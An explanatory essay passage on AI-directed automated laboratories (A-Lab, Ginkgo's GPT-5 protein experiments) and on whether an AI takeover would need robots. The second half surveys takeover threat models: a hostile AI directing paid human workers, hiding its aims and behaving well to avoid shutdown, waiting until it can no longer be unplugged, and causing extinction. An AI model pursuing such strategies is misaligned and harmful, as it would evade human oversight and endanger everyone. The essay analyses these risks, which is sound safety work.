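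Fixed machines are reliable in this way, but they do only the jobs that engineers built them for. *Generative design of inorganic materials* (2026) notes that automated work is still hard to scale up when a material needs high temperatures, complicated processing or several stages of manufacture. Some chemistry laboratories get more flexibility from mobile robots that carry samples between separate instruments. This task relies largely on navigation, which robots do comparatively well.

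### Adam and A-Lab

*The Automation of Science* (2009), by Ross King and colleagues at Aberystwyth University, describes Adam, the first well-known machine to go through the whole cycle of proposing and testing hypotheses. Adam studied baker's yeast. Its software proposed which genes might produce certain enzymes and chose yeast strains to test each hypothesis, and robot arms and incubators grew the strains. Adam tested 20 hypotheses and confirmed 12. A technician added supplies and removed waste, and the researchers checked some conclusions by hand. They also found that the literature already contained strong evidence for six of the 12, which Adam had missed because its database was incomplete.

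A-Lab, at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory in California, faced a harder handling problem because it makes inorganic materials from powders, which differ in density, hardness and flow. *An autonomous laboratory for the accelerated synthesis of inorganic materials* (Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues, 2023) describes the designers' solution. A machine weighs out the powders and mixes them with ethanol to make a slurry that an automatic pipette can transfer. After drying, a robot arm loads the samples into one of four furnaces. Once the samples cool, the machines shake each one with a small ball to grind it, sieve the powder onto a holder, flatten it and put it in an X-ray instrument.

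The software starts with up to five recipes for each target, based on about 33,000 published ones. If none of these starting recipes turns more than half of the sample into the target, a second program identifies which reactions went wrong and proposes new ingredients or temperatures.

In 17 days, A-Lab tried 353 recipes for 57 target materials and made 36 of the materials, by the corrected count. Only 30% of the recipes worked, so much of its success came from being able to keep trying. Published recipes were enough for 30 of the 36 materials, and the second program found recipes for the other six.

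People chose the targets, loaded the powders and containers, cleaned the X-ray holders and dealt with faults. Over a year and a half, the average fault rate was 3.9%. If that rate is per sample, a laboratory running 21 samples a day needs someone to step in almost daily.

A-Lab failed to make 17 materials, 11 of them because the reactions were too slow. The usual remedy is to grind the sample again and heat it for longer or at a higher temperature, but A-Lab wasn't set up to do this. When the researchers did it by hand, they obtained two more of the materials.

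### Were the materials new?

The team originally made a larger claim, saying in November 2023 that A-Lab had produced 41 new compounds out of 58 attempted, Chemistry World reports. Robert Palgrave, a chemist at University College London, soon objected to the quality of the analysis and joined Leslie Schoop of Princeton University to go through the results one by one.

Leeman, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Challenges in High-Throughput Inorganic Materials Prediction and Autonomous Synthesis*, concluded that A-Lab had discovered no new materials. They thought it had misidentified most of its products, often mistaking a mixture of known substances for the target.

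They also thought that about two-thirds of the claimed successes were probably known materials whose atoms are less ordered than predicted. The predictions gave every element its own positions in the crystal, but in real crystals similar elements often share positions at random, as sodium and potassium do in a mixed salt. The disordered version may have been known for decades. X-rays can sometimes barely distinguish it from the ordered one, because elements with similar numbers of electrons scatter X-rays similarly.

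VentureBeat's *AI meets materials science* reports that Gerbrand Ceder, who leads the A-Lab team, conceded that a person could do a better X-ray analysis than the software but said the aim was to show what an autonomous laboratory can achieve. In 2026, Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues published a formal correction, *Author Correction*, explaining that "new" had meant new to the prediction platform, "not necessarily new to science". They removed one compound that had been in the training data by mistake. A manual re-analysis, reviewed by other scientists, confirmed 36 of the remaining 40 successes and was inconclusive on the other four.

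The two sides still disagree about what was in some of the samples. They also defined success differently, since Szymanski and colleagues counted a partly disordered version of a target as a success. The corrected record is good evidence that A-Lab can make a chosen material but weak evidence that it can discover one. *Embodied AI for Scientific Discovery* (2026) recommends that every such study state whether it reports a design, a synthesized material, a measured property or a confirmed claim.

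Leeman and colleagues were impressed that machines could take over the laborious steps. Most of their objections concerned interpretation, which is supposed to be the easier half for AI. But interpretation also depends on handling samples, because a second kind of measurement can settle what X-ray diffraction leaves ambiguous. According to Recatala Gomez (2026), A-Lab has since added a measurement that identifies the elements in a sample, and now works on battery materials.

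### GPT-5 in Ginkgo's laboratory

A-Lab relied on specialised programs, but a general language model can now do much of the same work. OpenAI connected GPT-5 to Ginkgo's laboratory to find a cheaper way of making proteins without living cells. The method mixes DNA with the contents of broken-up bacteria and dozens of other ingredients to produce the protein the DNA encodes. Smith and colleagues measured success by the cost per gram of a standard fluorescent protein.

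GPT-5 proposed a batch of mixtures, and a program checked that the machines could make them. The laboratory made the mixtures, kept them warm for about 20 hours and measured how brightly they glowed. GPT-5 analysed the results and designed the next batch. In six rounds over six months, it designed 480 plates with almost 30,000 different mixtures. The cost fell to $422 a gram, from $698 for the best published result.

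Only two of the 480 plates had basic design errors. In one, GPT-5 converted units incorrectly and filled every well with only glucose and ribose, so the plate produced no protein.

People still prepared the ingredients, loaded and unloaded the machines, and wrote all the instructions that controlled the instruments. When early results varied too much between identical wells, they reformulated several solutions so that the dispensers could measure them accurately. They bought the extra ingredients GPT-5 proposed, except for most of the enzymes, which weren't on sale. The $422 result came from small tubes that they filled by hand. The same recipe yielded about ten times as much protein in those tubes as in the robots' plates, probably because more oxygen reached the mixture.

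People also deserve part of the credit for the saving. Bacterial extract and DNA made up more than 90% of the cost of the earlier recipe, and Ginkgo specified a fixed, smaller amount of both for every well. By a rough calculation from the published costs, this alone would have cut the price to about $560 at the same yield, which is half of the improvement. The rest came from cheaper ingredients and a higher yield, but Ginkgo's staff improved the extract and the DNA partway through, so GPT-5's contribution is hard to isolate.

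The result may not hold for every protein either. When the team tried one of the best recipes on 12 other proteins, a standard test clearly showed six and a more sensitive test detected nine.

### Designs from GPT-6 and the next laboratories

OpenAI's newer models can design the proteins themselves. OpenAI's *GPT-6 models demonstrate intrinsic protein-design capabilities*, published in November 2026, reports evidence that designs bound to each of the five target molecules tested. *OpenAI发布GPT-6蛋白质设计预印本* (2026), from the Chinese news site Phoenix (凤凰网), reports that 35 of 322 designs bound, or 10.9%, compared with 19% in the original paper on RFdiffusion, a specialised design program.

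GPT-6.2 supplied only the three-dimensional shapes. Specialised models turned these into amino acid sequences and chose which to test. The laboratory tests were done in partnership with the protein company Onava. The models did much better when they started from something that already worked. When they redesigned the binding parts of six small antibodies, 70% of the new versions bound.

A low success rate matters less when designs are easy to test. If each design has an independent 10.9% chance of binding, testing about 26 gives a 95% chance of at least one success. At 19%, it takes about 14. An automated laboratory can easily test the 12 extra designs, so better automation of the physical work can partly make up for worse designs.

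Other companies are building laboratories on this principle. Google DeepMind said in December 2025 that it would open an automated materials laboratory in Britain in 2026, where robots would make and examine hundreds of materials a day, about ten times A-Lab's pace or more. Periodic Labs, a start-up whose founders include one of A-Lab's co-authors, raised $300 million in 2025 to combine AI with automated experiments in physics and chemistry. Lila Sciences has raised more for laboratories that also cover biology. These sums reflect investors' expectations, which, as with humanoids, are a poor guide to what the machines can do.

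### The bottleneck sum

How much does a project gain if AI makes only the thinking faster? Let p be the share of the time that goes on thinking, and s the number of times faster it becomes:

Speed-up = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

If thinking takes 40% of a project and becomes instant, the other 60% still takes as long as before, so the project runs 1/0.6, or about 1.7, times as fast. This follows from Amdahl's law, a rule in computer science.

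Suppose a project takes 100 days, with 40 spent on thinking, 35 on handling and 25 on waiting for cells to grow.

| Change | Thinking | Handling | Waiting | Total days | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 40 | 35 | 25 | 100 | 1 |
| Thinking becomes instant | 0 | 35 | 25 | 60 | 1.7 |
| Handling becomes five times faster | 40 | 7 | 25 | 72 | 1.4 |
| Both | 0 | 7 | 25 | 32 | 3.1 |
| Thinking and handling both become instant | 0 | 0 | 25 | 25 | 4 |

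Faster handling saves 28 days either way, but that is a much larger share of a 60-day project than of a 100-day one. Progress in language models therefore makes laboratory robots more valuable. After both improvements, most of the remaining time is spent waiting for biological processes, such as yeast division, that robots cannot speed up.

In Ginkgo's project, waiting took six rounds of 20 hours, or five days out of six months. The first three rounds took about four months for 242 plates, and the last three took two months for 238, so most of the delay seems to have come from getting the process to work and from how many plates the laboratory could run.

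Medicine is at the other extreme. Insilico Medicine used AI to find rentosertib, a drug for lung scarring. The project started in about 2019 and took about 18 months to produce a compound worth developing. In September 2026, the company announced that it had treated the first patient in a Phase 3 trial, the large trial that usually comes before approval. The trial has to follow patients long enough to see whether their lungs keep getting worse. The lead investigator expects approval to take another three to four years if all goes well. The whole project will then have taken ten or eleven years, so it would have been only about 1.2 times as fast if the first 18 months had been instant.

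### First to yield, or the brake?

Companies that build automated laboratories expect them to take over much of the physical work of science soon. OpenAI's *GPT‑5 lowers the cost of cell-free protein synthesis* (2026) argues that the bottleneck in much of life science is how quickly researchers can repeat the cycle of experimenting and learning from the results, which these laboratories are meant to speed up. A founder of Ginkgo told SynBioBeta that more and more experiments would move to laboratories where supplies are the main cost. Smith and colleagues expect this to happen within a few years. OpenAI and Ginkgo both sell what such laboratories use, but their argument has some force because the machines already exist, a single building can serve many customers, and the work doesn't require a robot that can operate in an unfamiliar home.

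Laboratories may slow research because ideas now arrive faster than they can be tested. Google DeepMind's GNoME program predicted 2.2 million stable crystals. At A-Lab's rate of 57 targets in 17 days, trying them all would take about 1,800 years. More laboratories would help, but each one needs instruments, supplies and staff, while another copy of a language model needs only computing power.

That calculation assumes every candidate is worth making, and probably most aren't. *Embodied AI for Scientific Discovery* cites a critique by the materials scientists Anthony Cheetham and Ram Seshadri, who found little evidence that GNoME's candidates were new, credible and useful at once. A model that was better at predicting which candidates were worth making would discard most of them before anyone tried to make them.

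The bottleneck calculation leaves this out because it assumes a fixed number of experiments. If better thinking halved the number of rounds in the 100-day project, it would halve the handling and waiting too. If the thinking were also instant, the project would take 30 days, slightly less than with robots five times as fast. Similarly, about nine in ten drugs that enter human trials fail, so a model that doubled the success rate would halve the number of trials needed for each new drug, even if each trial took as long as before.

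Nobody has yet shown an improvement of that size across a whole field. A-Lab still failed with 70% of its recipes, and GPT-5 needed almost 30,000 mixtures. For now, AI-directed laboratories get results mainly by running many experiments, which makes physical handling more important.

Both views are probably right about different kinds of work. Running experiments that fit into standard plates is likely to be among the first skilled manual jobs that machines take over, and by about 2030 a large company could have machines do most of its routine screening, with a small staff to load and repair them. Work with powders, furnaces and several stages of processing will take longer to automate, because engineers have to build a new station for each operation. Replacing the people who mix solutions, clean holders and clear jams requires robots with general dexterity. A laboratory that still needs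 one of those people for an hour a day cannot run without human hands, even if people do little of the thinking.

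## Would an AI takeover have to wait for robots?

AI systems could probably gain decisive power without robots, because people could do the physical work for them. To survive without people, AI systems would need robots able to do nearly every job in mining, manufacturing and repair, or some new technology that could replace such robots. Slow progress in robotics therefore protects much better against human extinction than against a loss of human control.

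### Three physical needs

Writers use "takeover" for different outcomes. Holden Karnofsky's essay *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined* (Cold Takes, 2022) is about AI systems killing, enslaving or forcibly containing everyone. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) describes people slowly losing the ability to command resources or influence events, without any attack. In both cases AI systems end up with decisive power that people can't take back, which is a workable definition of a takeover.

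An AI takeover could involve three physical needs. Gaining control means getting enough people, institutions or machines to act on the AI's decisions. Keeping control means preventing people from later cutting off the electricity or shutting down the computers. Physical self-sufficiency means keeping power, chips and machines running without human labour.

Dictators have gained and kept control of countries without being self-sufficient. They gave orders, enough soldiers and officials obeyed, and other people grew the food. An AI might be in a similar position, since much of the world's work already happens because somebody sent an instruction and a payment. Alt, Burns-Mill and Nelson, who are starting a research group on robot safety, write that digital intelligence acts on the physical world "only through human hands", but an AI might be able to instruct and pay people to do what it needs.

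### Gaining control through people

Karnofsky argues that AI systems wouldn't have to be cleverer than people to defeat them, because there could be so many of them. He imagines a system that can do whatever a person can do while working remotely from a computer. Suppose that training it takes 10³⁰ operations and running one copy takes 10¹⁴ operations a second. The computing power used for training could then run the system for

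10³⁰ / 10¹⁴ = 10¹⁶ seconds ≈ 300 million years

That is enough for 300 million copies to work for a year, a number equal to about 6% of the world's working-age population. The copies could also earn money to pay for more computers.

Karnofsky argues that these workers wouldn't need bodies to be a threat, because they could pay or persuade people to help them and could operate machines remotely. He compares them to a huge population of highly skilled people on another planet trying to bring down civilisation over the internet. He thinks we would be right to worry about such people even though they couldn't touch anything on Earth.

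The comparison is persuasive about the AI systems' influence, but it also shows how much they would depend on people. There would be nearly 19,000 copies for every humanoid robot built in 2025, so people would have to do almost all the physical work. Karnofsky also assumes that the AI systems would coordinate with each other against humanity, and leaves their reasons for turning against people to other essays. If many of them sided with people, their numbers would help the defence as much as the attack.

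The fictional scenario AI 2027 describes a quieter route to takeover, in which an AI becomes an adviser to senior officials by the end of 2027 and gains influence mostly by giving good advice. The story doesn't depend on superhuman persuasion. AI 2027 says it would still make sense if the AI were only as good at politics as a typical corporate lobbyist, partly because officials already want to use the AI against China.

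AI 2027 describes December 2027 as probably the last month in which people had a plausible chance of keeping control, and mass production of robots comes later in the story. Both this scenario and Karnofsky's essay depend on language, reasoning and software, the abilities that arrived early. A ten-year delay in dexterous robots would hardly affect the stage at which people lose control.

### Keeping the electricity on

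An AI that had gained influence would still depend on people to run power stations, replace broken parts and guard buildings. The AI in the scenario therefore doesn't attempt an open coup in 2027, when people could probably still "pull the plug". It waits until they have built it an economy of robots.

In the AI 2027 scenario, the United States and China set up special economic zones in 2028, where AI plans the work and governments waive most regulations. People who have lost their jobs move there for very high pay. The AI gives them detailed instructions through phones and augmented-reality glasses. By the end of the year the factories are making a million robots a month, and in 2030 the AI kills nearly everyone.

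A million a month is 12 million a year, more than the 5 to 10 million that Denain and Rivière call plausible two years later. In the scenario, superintelligent managers make this possible by doing better than human ones. But they would still need factories, gears and robot hands that work. If dexterous robots took ten years longer, people would keep doing the factory work, and the AI would remain vulnerable to a shutdown throughout that time.

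How much this would help depends on whether people would still want to shut the AI down. In the scenario, the AI cures diseases and ends poverty, and most of those who suspected it have changed their minds or are now ridiculed. The wait for robots would therefore postpone the killing but not the earlier loss of control.

Human workers might also stand in for robots for quite a long time. In an interview with Luisa Rodriguez for the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote the scenario, discussed two ways to start a robot economy before robots improve much. Superintelligent software might control today's robots well enough for them to weld and build, or it might coach unskilled workers through construction tasks by phone. The second needs no advance in robotics, but the first works only if robots are limited mainly by their software, and the weakness of today's robot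 hands is a reason to doubt that.

Widespread robots would also make it easier for an AI to gain control in the first place. In *Averting a Robot Catastrophe*, a paper for RAND, Vermeer, Bonds and colleagues (2025) warn that millions of robots could be "a software update away" from serving a hostile AI. They are most concerned about robots that combine mobility, skilled hands and powerful onboard computers with AI that can do any intellectual task. A robot that can do only one job is much less useful to an attacker, so they recommend designing robots for specialised work where possible.

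On this argument, slow progress in robotics protects people because AI has to rely on human workers for longer and a hostile AI would have fewer capable machines to use. The protection is incomplete, since millions of drones and simpler robots already exist. The robotics industry is also trying to sell machines that would weaken it, because customers would pay more for a robot that can do everything.

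### Could AI keep itself running?

In January 2026, Ajeya Cotra of METR proposed a test for physical self-sufficiency. Cotra asks whether AI systems could keep copying themselves indefinitely if every human suddenly died. At first they might make room for more copies by writing more efficient software. Eventually they would have to mine quartz, turn it into silicon, make chips, construct buildings and power stations, and repair all of it.

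She thinks this could happen within five years and is more likely than not within ten. In a conversation in Asterisk, the journalist Timothy B. Lee gave it less than a 10% chance within 20 years. His median estimate was 50 years, and he gave a 10% to 20% chance that it would never happen.

They disagree partly about scattered, irregular jobs. Lee mentions repairing cables on telephone poles, working in crawl spaces and dealing with problems at a particular mine in Chile. A robot might do 99% of such a job, but a person has to be there for the rest. The same problem holds back household robots. Chip factories are more uniform, and Lee suspects that most of their routine work is already automated.

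They also disagree about knowledge that nobody has written down. Lee thinks that if everyone in the semiconductor industry disappeared but left behind the machines and textbooks, the rest of humanity could take decades to restart production, because they would lack what thousands of workers know about the quirks of specific machines. Cotra replies that companies will have a strong incentive to train AI on this knowledge, and that a sufficiently capable AI could do the work badly at first and improve by trial and error. Her reply is stronger for adjusting a machine's settings than for repairing it, since repairs also need hands.

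Cotra guesses that the present AI population depends on the work of tens of millions of people, and she would like someone to measure the number. If it is 30 million, getting it down to 1,000 would take about 15 halvings. The number would have to halve every eight months to get there within Cotra's ten years, or every three years and four months within Lee's 50 years. It may well be rising now, because companies are building so many data centres.

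In another post on Planned Obsolescence, Cotra explains why she expects AI to master research before production. She defines three stages for any sector. At adequacy, machines can make at least some progress with no people. At parity, losing the machines would do more damage than losing the people. At supremacy, output would rise if the people left. Farming hasn't reached even adequacy, because its tractors and harvesters would stand still without people.

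She thinks AI research is close to adequacy and could reach supremacy within about five years. The resulting systems might learn physical skills from far less data than today's systems need. Producing AI, including chips and power, would then mainly require making enough robots and putting the systems to work. Learning from less data could make the gap between research and production quite short if a shortage of training data is holding robots back. It would help less if the main obstacles are weak fingers, worn motors and slow factory construction.

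### Extinction and the need to carry on

A RAND team led by Michael Vermeer studied the narrower question of whether AI could kill every human. In Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* (2025), Vermeer writes that the team's starting hypothesis was that no one could describe a scenario in which AI was conclusively an extinction threat. They examined nuclear war, disease and climate change, and concluded that causing extinction would be very hard but not impossible.

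They found that an AI would need four things:

- the aim of causing extinction
- control of the physical systems that make the threat possible
- the ability to persuade people to help and to hide what it was doing
- the ability to carry on without people

If it lacked any one of them, the attempt would fail. Persuasion relies on language, so it depends little on robotics. Carrying on without people is close to Cotra's self-sufficiency, although an AI would need to last only long enough to finish, not indefinitely. A delay in robotics would therefore probably postpone extinction, unless the AI found some other way to act.

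*Yes RAND, AI Could Really Cause Human Extinction*, Existential Risk Observatory's reply to the study, argues that loss of control would come first, and that an AI with secure control could then wait as long as it liked for whatever it still lacked. This is a good answer to anyone who takes the RAND study as reassurance about takeovers in general. But the reply assumes that control would last, and an AI that still relied on millions of human workers would have to keep control for years without making a serious mistake.

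The need for self-sufficiency also wouldn't restrain an AI whose plans don't depend on surviving, one that overestimates how well it could manage alone, or one that people are using as a weapon.

### Inventing a way around robots

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who argue in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* that superintelligent AI would kill everyone, don't think the robotics industry's progress matters much. When an interviewer on the podcast Bankless suggested in 2023 that an AI confined to the internet would need some advance in robotics before it could act in the world, Yudkowsky replied, "No, it depends on the AI being smart" (*Transcript: Yudkowsky on Bankless follow-up Q&A*).

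He compared people with chimpanzees. People went beyond using sticks and grass more cleverly and invented new technology. A superintelligence would likewise invent its own tools. It would probably use human hands at first, because that would be the quickest start, and then replace them with something faster and more reliable. His main example is manufacturing with molecule-sized machinery, which the engineer Eric Drexler analysed in the book *Nanosystems*.

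*Why did you write the ending in the way that you did?*, a page on the book's website, accepts that the exact technologies in the story are speculative. It argues that it is easier to predict that a superintelligence's technology would work close to the limits set by physics. Living cells copy themselves from common materials, so tiny machines that do the same wouldn't break any physical law.

But we can know that something is possible without knowing how long it will take to invent. Lee points out that aeroplanes outperform birds in some ways, yet nobody can build a machine with a bird's energy efficiency that can land on a branch. He thinks self-repairing machines might need a new approach that takes decades to develop. Even a much better thinker would probably also need experiments to develop new technology.

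If Yudkowsky and Soares are right, a ten-year delay in ordinary robots would barely affect their scenario unless the AI needed good robots to build its first new machines. Cotra also takes their scenario seriously. She told Asterisk that it was hard to put a very low upper limit on its probability, and it is one reason her forecast is earlier than Lee's. The record of robot forecasts provides little evidence about the scenario, because those forecasts concerned machines that human engineers were building.

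### Losing influence without a coup

Kulveit and colleagues describe a danger that doesn't require any AI to seek power. They argue that economies, governments and cultures serve people reasonably well partly because they need people to function. Businesses need workers and customers, and states need taxpayers, officials and soldiers. In the United States, about 60% of national income goes to labour, and consumer spending is about 70% of the economy. If AI did the work, companies and governments would have less reason to provide what people want, even if people could still vote.

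Kulveit and colleagues distinguish relative from absolute disempowerment. In the relative case, people stay comfortable, or even get richer, while AI systems make more and more of the decisions. In the absolute case, people struggle to obtain necessities because land, energy and materials go to other uses.

Slow robotics would affect these two outcomes differently. Suppose half of American wages pay for work that needs skilled hands, and AI takes over everything else. At unchanged wages, labour's share of income would fall from 60% to 30%. Manual workers might earn more for a while, because every project would need their scarce labour. In a simple model in *Gradual Disempowerment*, wages rise at first and then collapse shortly before machines can do every task. Slow progress in robotics would delay the collapse.

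An economy that relied on millions of plumbers and electricians would have to keep them fed, housed and reasonably healthy. That makes absolute disempowerment less likely while the dependence lasts. It does much less to prevent relative disempowerment, because people whose labour was necessary have often had very little say in how their country is run. Without any robots, a government could take its policies from AI, a company could let AI choose its investments, and people could get most of their news and companionship from AI.

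*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of gradual scenarios, points out that they all assume uninterrupted technological progress. A long delay in robotics would partly interrupt that progress. Such a scenario would then probably unfold unevenly, with people keeping much of the physical work but losing influence over what the work was for.

### What a ten-year delay would change

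The table assumes that dexterous robots arrive ten years later than they otherwise would, while AI continues to improve at reasoning, language and software.

| Position | Dependence on robots | Dependence on human cooperation | Dependence on new technology | Effect of the delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Karnofsky: defeat by numbers | Low at first | High at first | Moderate | Changes its form, with people doing more of the work |
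| Yudkowsky and Soares: superior technology | Low | Brief | Very high | Leaves it almost untouched |
| AI 2027: robot economy, then takeover | High | High until the robots exist | High | Postpones the ending, but not the loss of control |
| Vermeer: extinction | High, unless something replaces them | High until late in the attempt | Uncertain | Probably postpones it |
| Kulveit and colleagues: gradual loss of influence | Low for culture and government, higher for the economy | High, since people choose to adopt AI | Low | Changes its form and delays the worst outcome |
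| Cotra: self-sufficient AI | High, unless something replaces them | None once achieved | High if it replaces robots | Postpones it, unless AI invents a substitute |

The positions reach different conclusions, but in nearly all of them AI relies on people at first. The main disagreement is over how long that reliance lasts and what ends it.

### "Robots are late, so we are safe"

This inference would be sound if a takeover needed robots, nothing else could do their job, and people would refuse to do it. The scenarios above give reasons to doubt each condition. The inference is more convincing for human extinction alone, because an AI that killed the people it depended on before it could replace them would soon stop running.

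Even if complete self-sufficiency comes later than forecast, it may not be far away. AI could begin automating its own supply chain in factories long before robots could cope with an ordinary kitchen. The scattered repair work that Lee describes would take longest to automate, and it is the best reason to expect that delay.

### "Language came early, so physical control will too"

The record offers little support for this inference if physical control means control through robots. Language capabilities came early because AI systems could learn from existing text and practice easily on computers, and robot hands have had neither advantage.

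Skilled robots aren't necessarily decades away. If better AI solved the remaining software problems, every robot with suitable hardware could improve within weeks. But AI's early success at writing essays doesn't show that such a solution is close.

An AI could exert physical control through people instead of robots. This would depend on giving clear instructions, paying for work and winning trust, so it could arrive about as early as the language abilities it relies on. In one small, harmless example, staff loaded Ginkgo's machines for GPT-5.

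### Leverage, and a motive to persuade

If reasoning stays far ahead of robotics, the world could spend a decade or more with AI that is better than people at most mental work but can't maintain its own power supply. People would then have considerable leverage, because they could refuse to work for a system they didn't trust.

That leverage might be weaker than it seems. If AI needs 30 million workers, it needs only about one in 170 of the world's five billion people of working age. Everyone else could refuse and it would still have enough. Refusals would matter most if the workers were hard to replace, as experienced chip technicians are today. But if an AI could tell anyone with a camera and an earpiece exactly what to do, almost any willing person could replace someone who refused. Lee thinks an AI could run a society of willing workers this way a decade or more before robots could do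 everything, but he doubts that people would put up with it and thinks the AI would need tens of millions of workers.

A data centre stops soon after it loses electricity, but it can keep running on its existing chips for years after the supply of new ones ends. Electricity workers would therefore have more immediate leverage than chip workers, even though chip workers are harder to replace. Using any of this leverage would also harm people once hospitals, banks and governments relied on the same computers.

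Dependence on people would also give a hostile AI a strong motive to win them over by being helpful, paying well and not alarming anyone. A trustworthy AI would behave in much the same way, so years of good behaviour would be weaker evidence of good intentions than they seemed. But an AI that needed human labour for decades would also have reason to strike a fair bargain with people and keep it. Researchers could use the delay to find out what such systems were really aiming at.

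People would lose most of their leverage before machines took over the last human job. Cotra is especially concerned about the point at which AI needs only thousands or hundreds of people, because a small group of volunteers or people acting under threat might then be enough. Robots could bring that about without matching human hands at everything, as long as they reduced the remaining work to what such a group could do.
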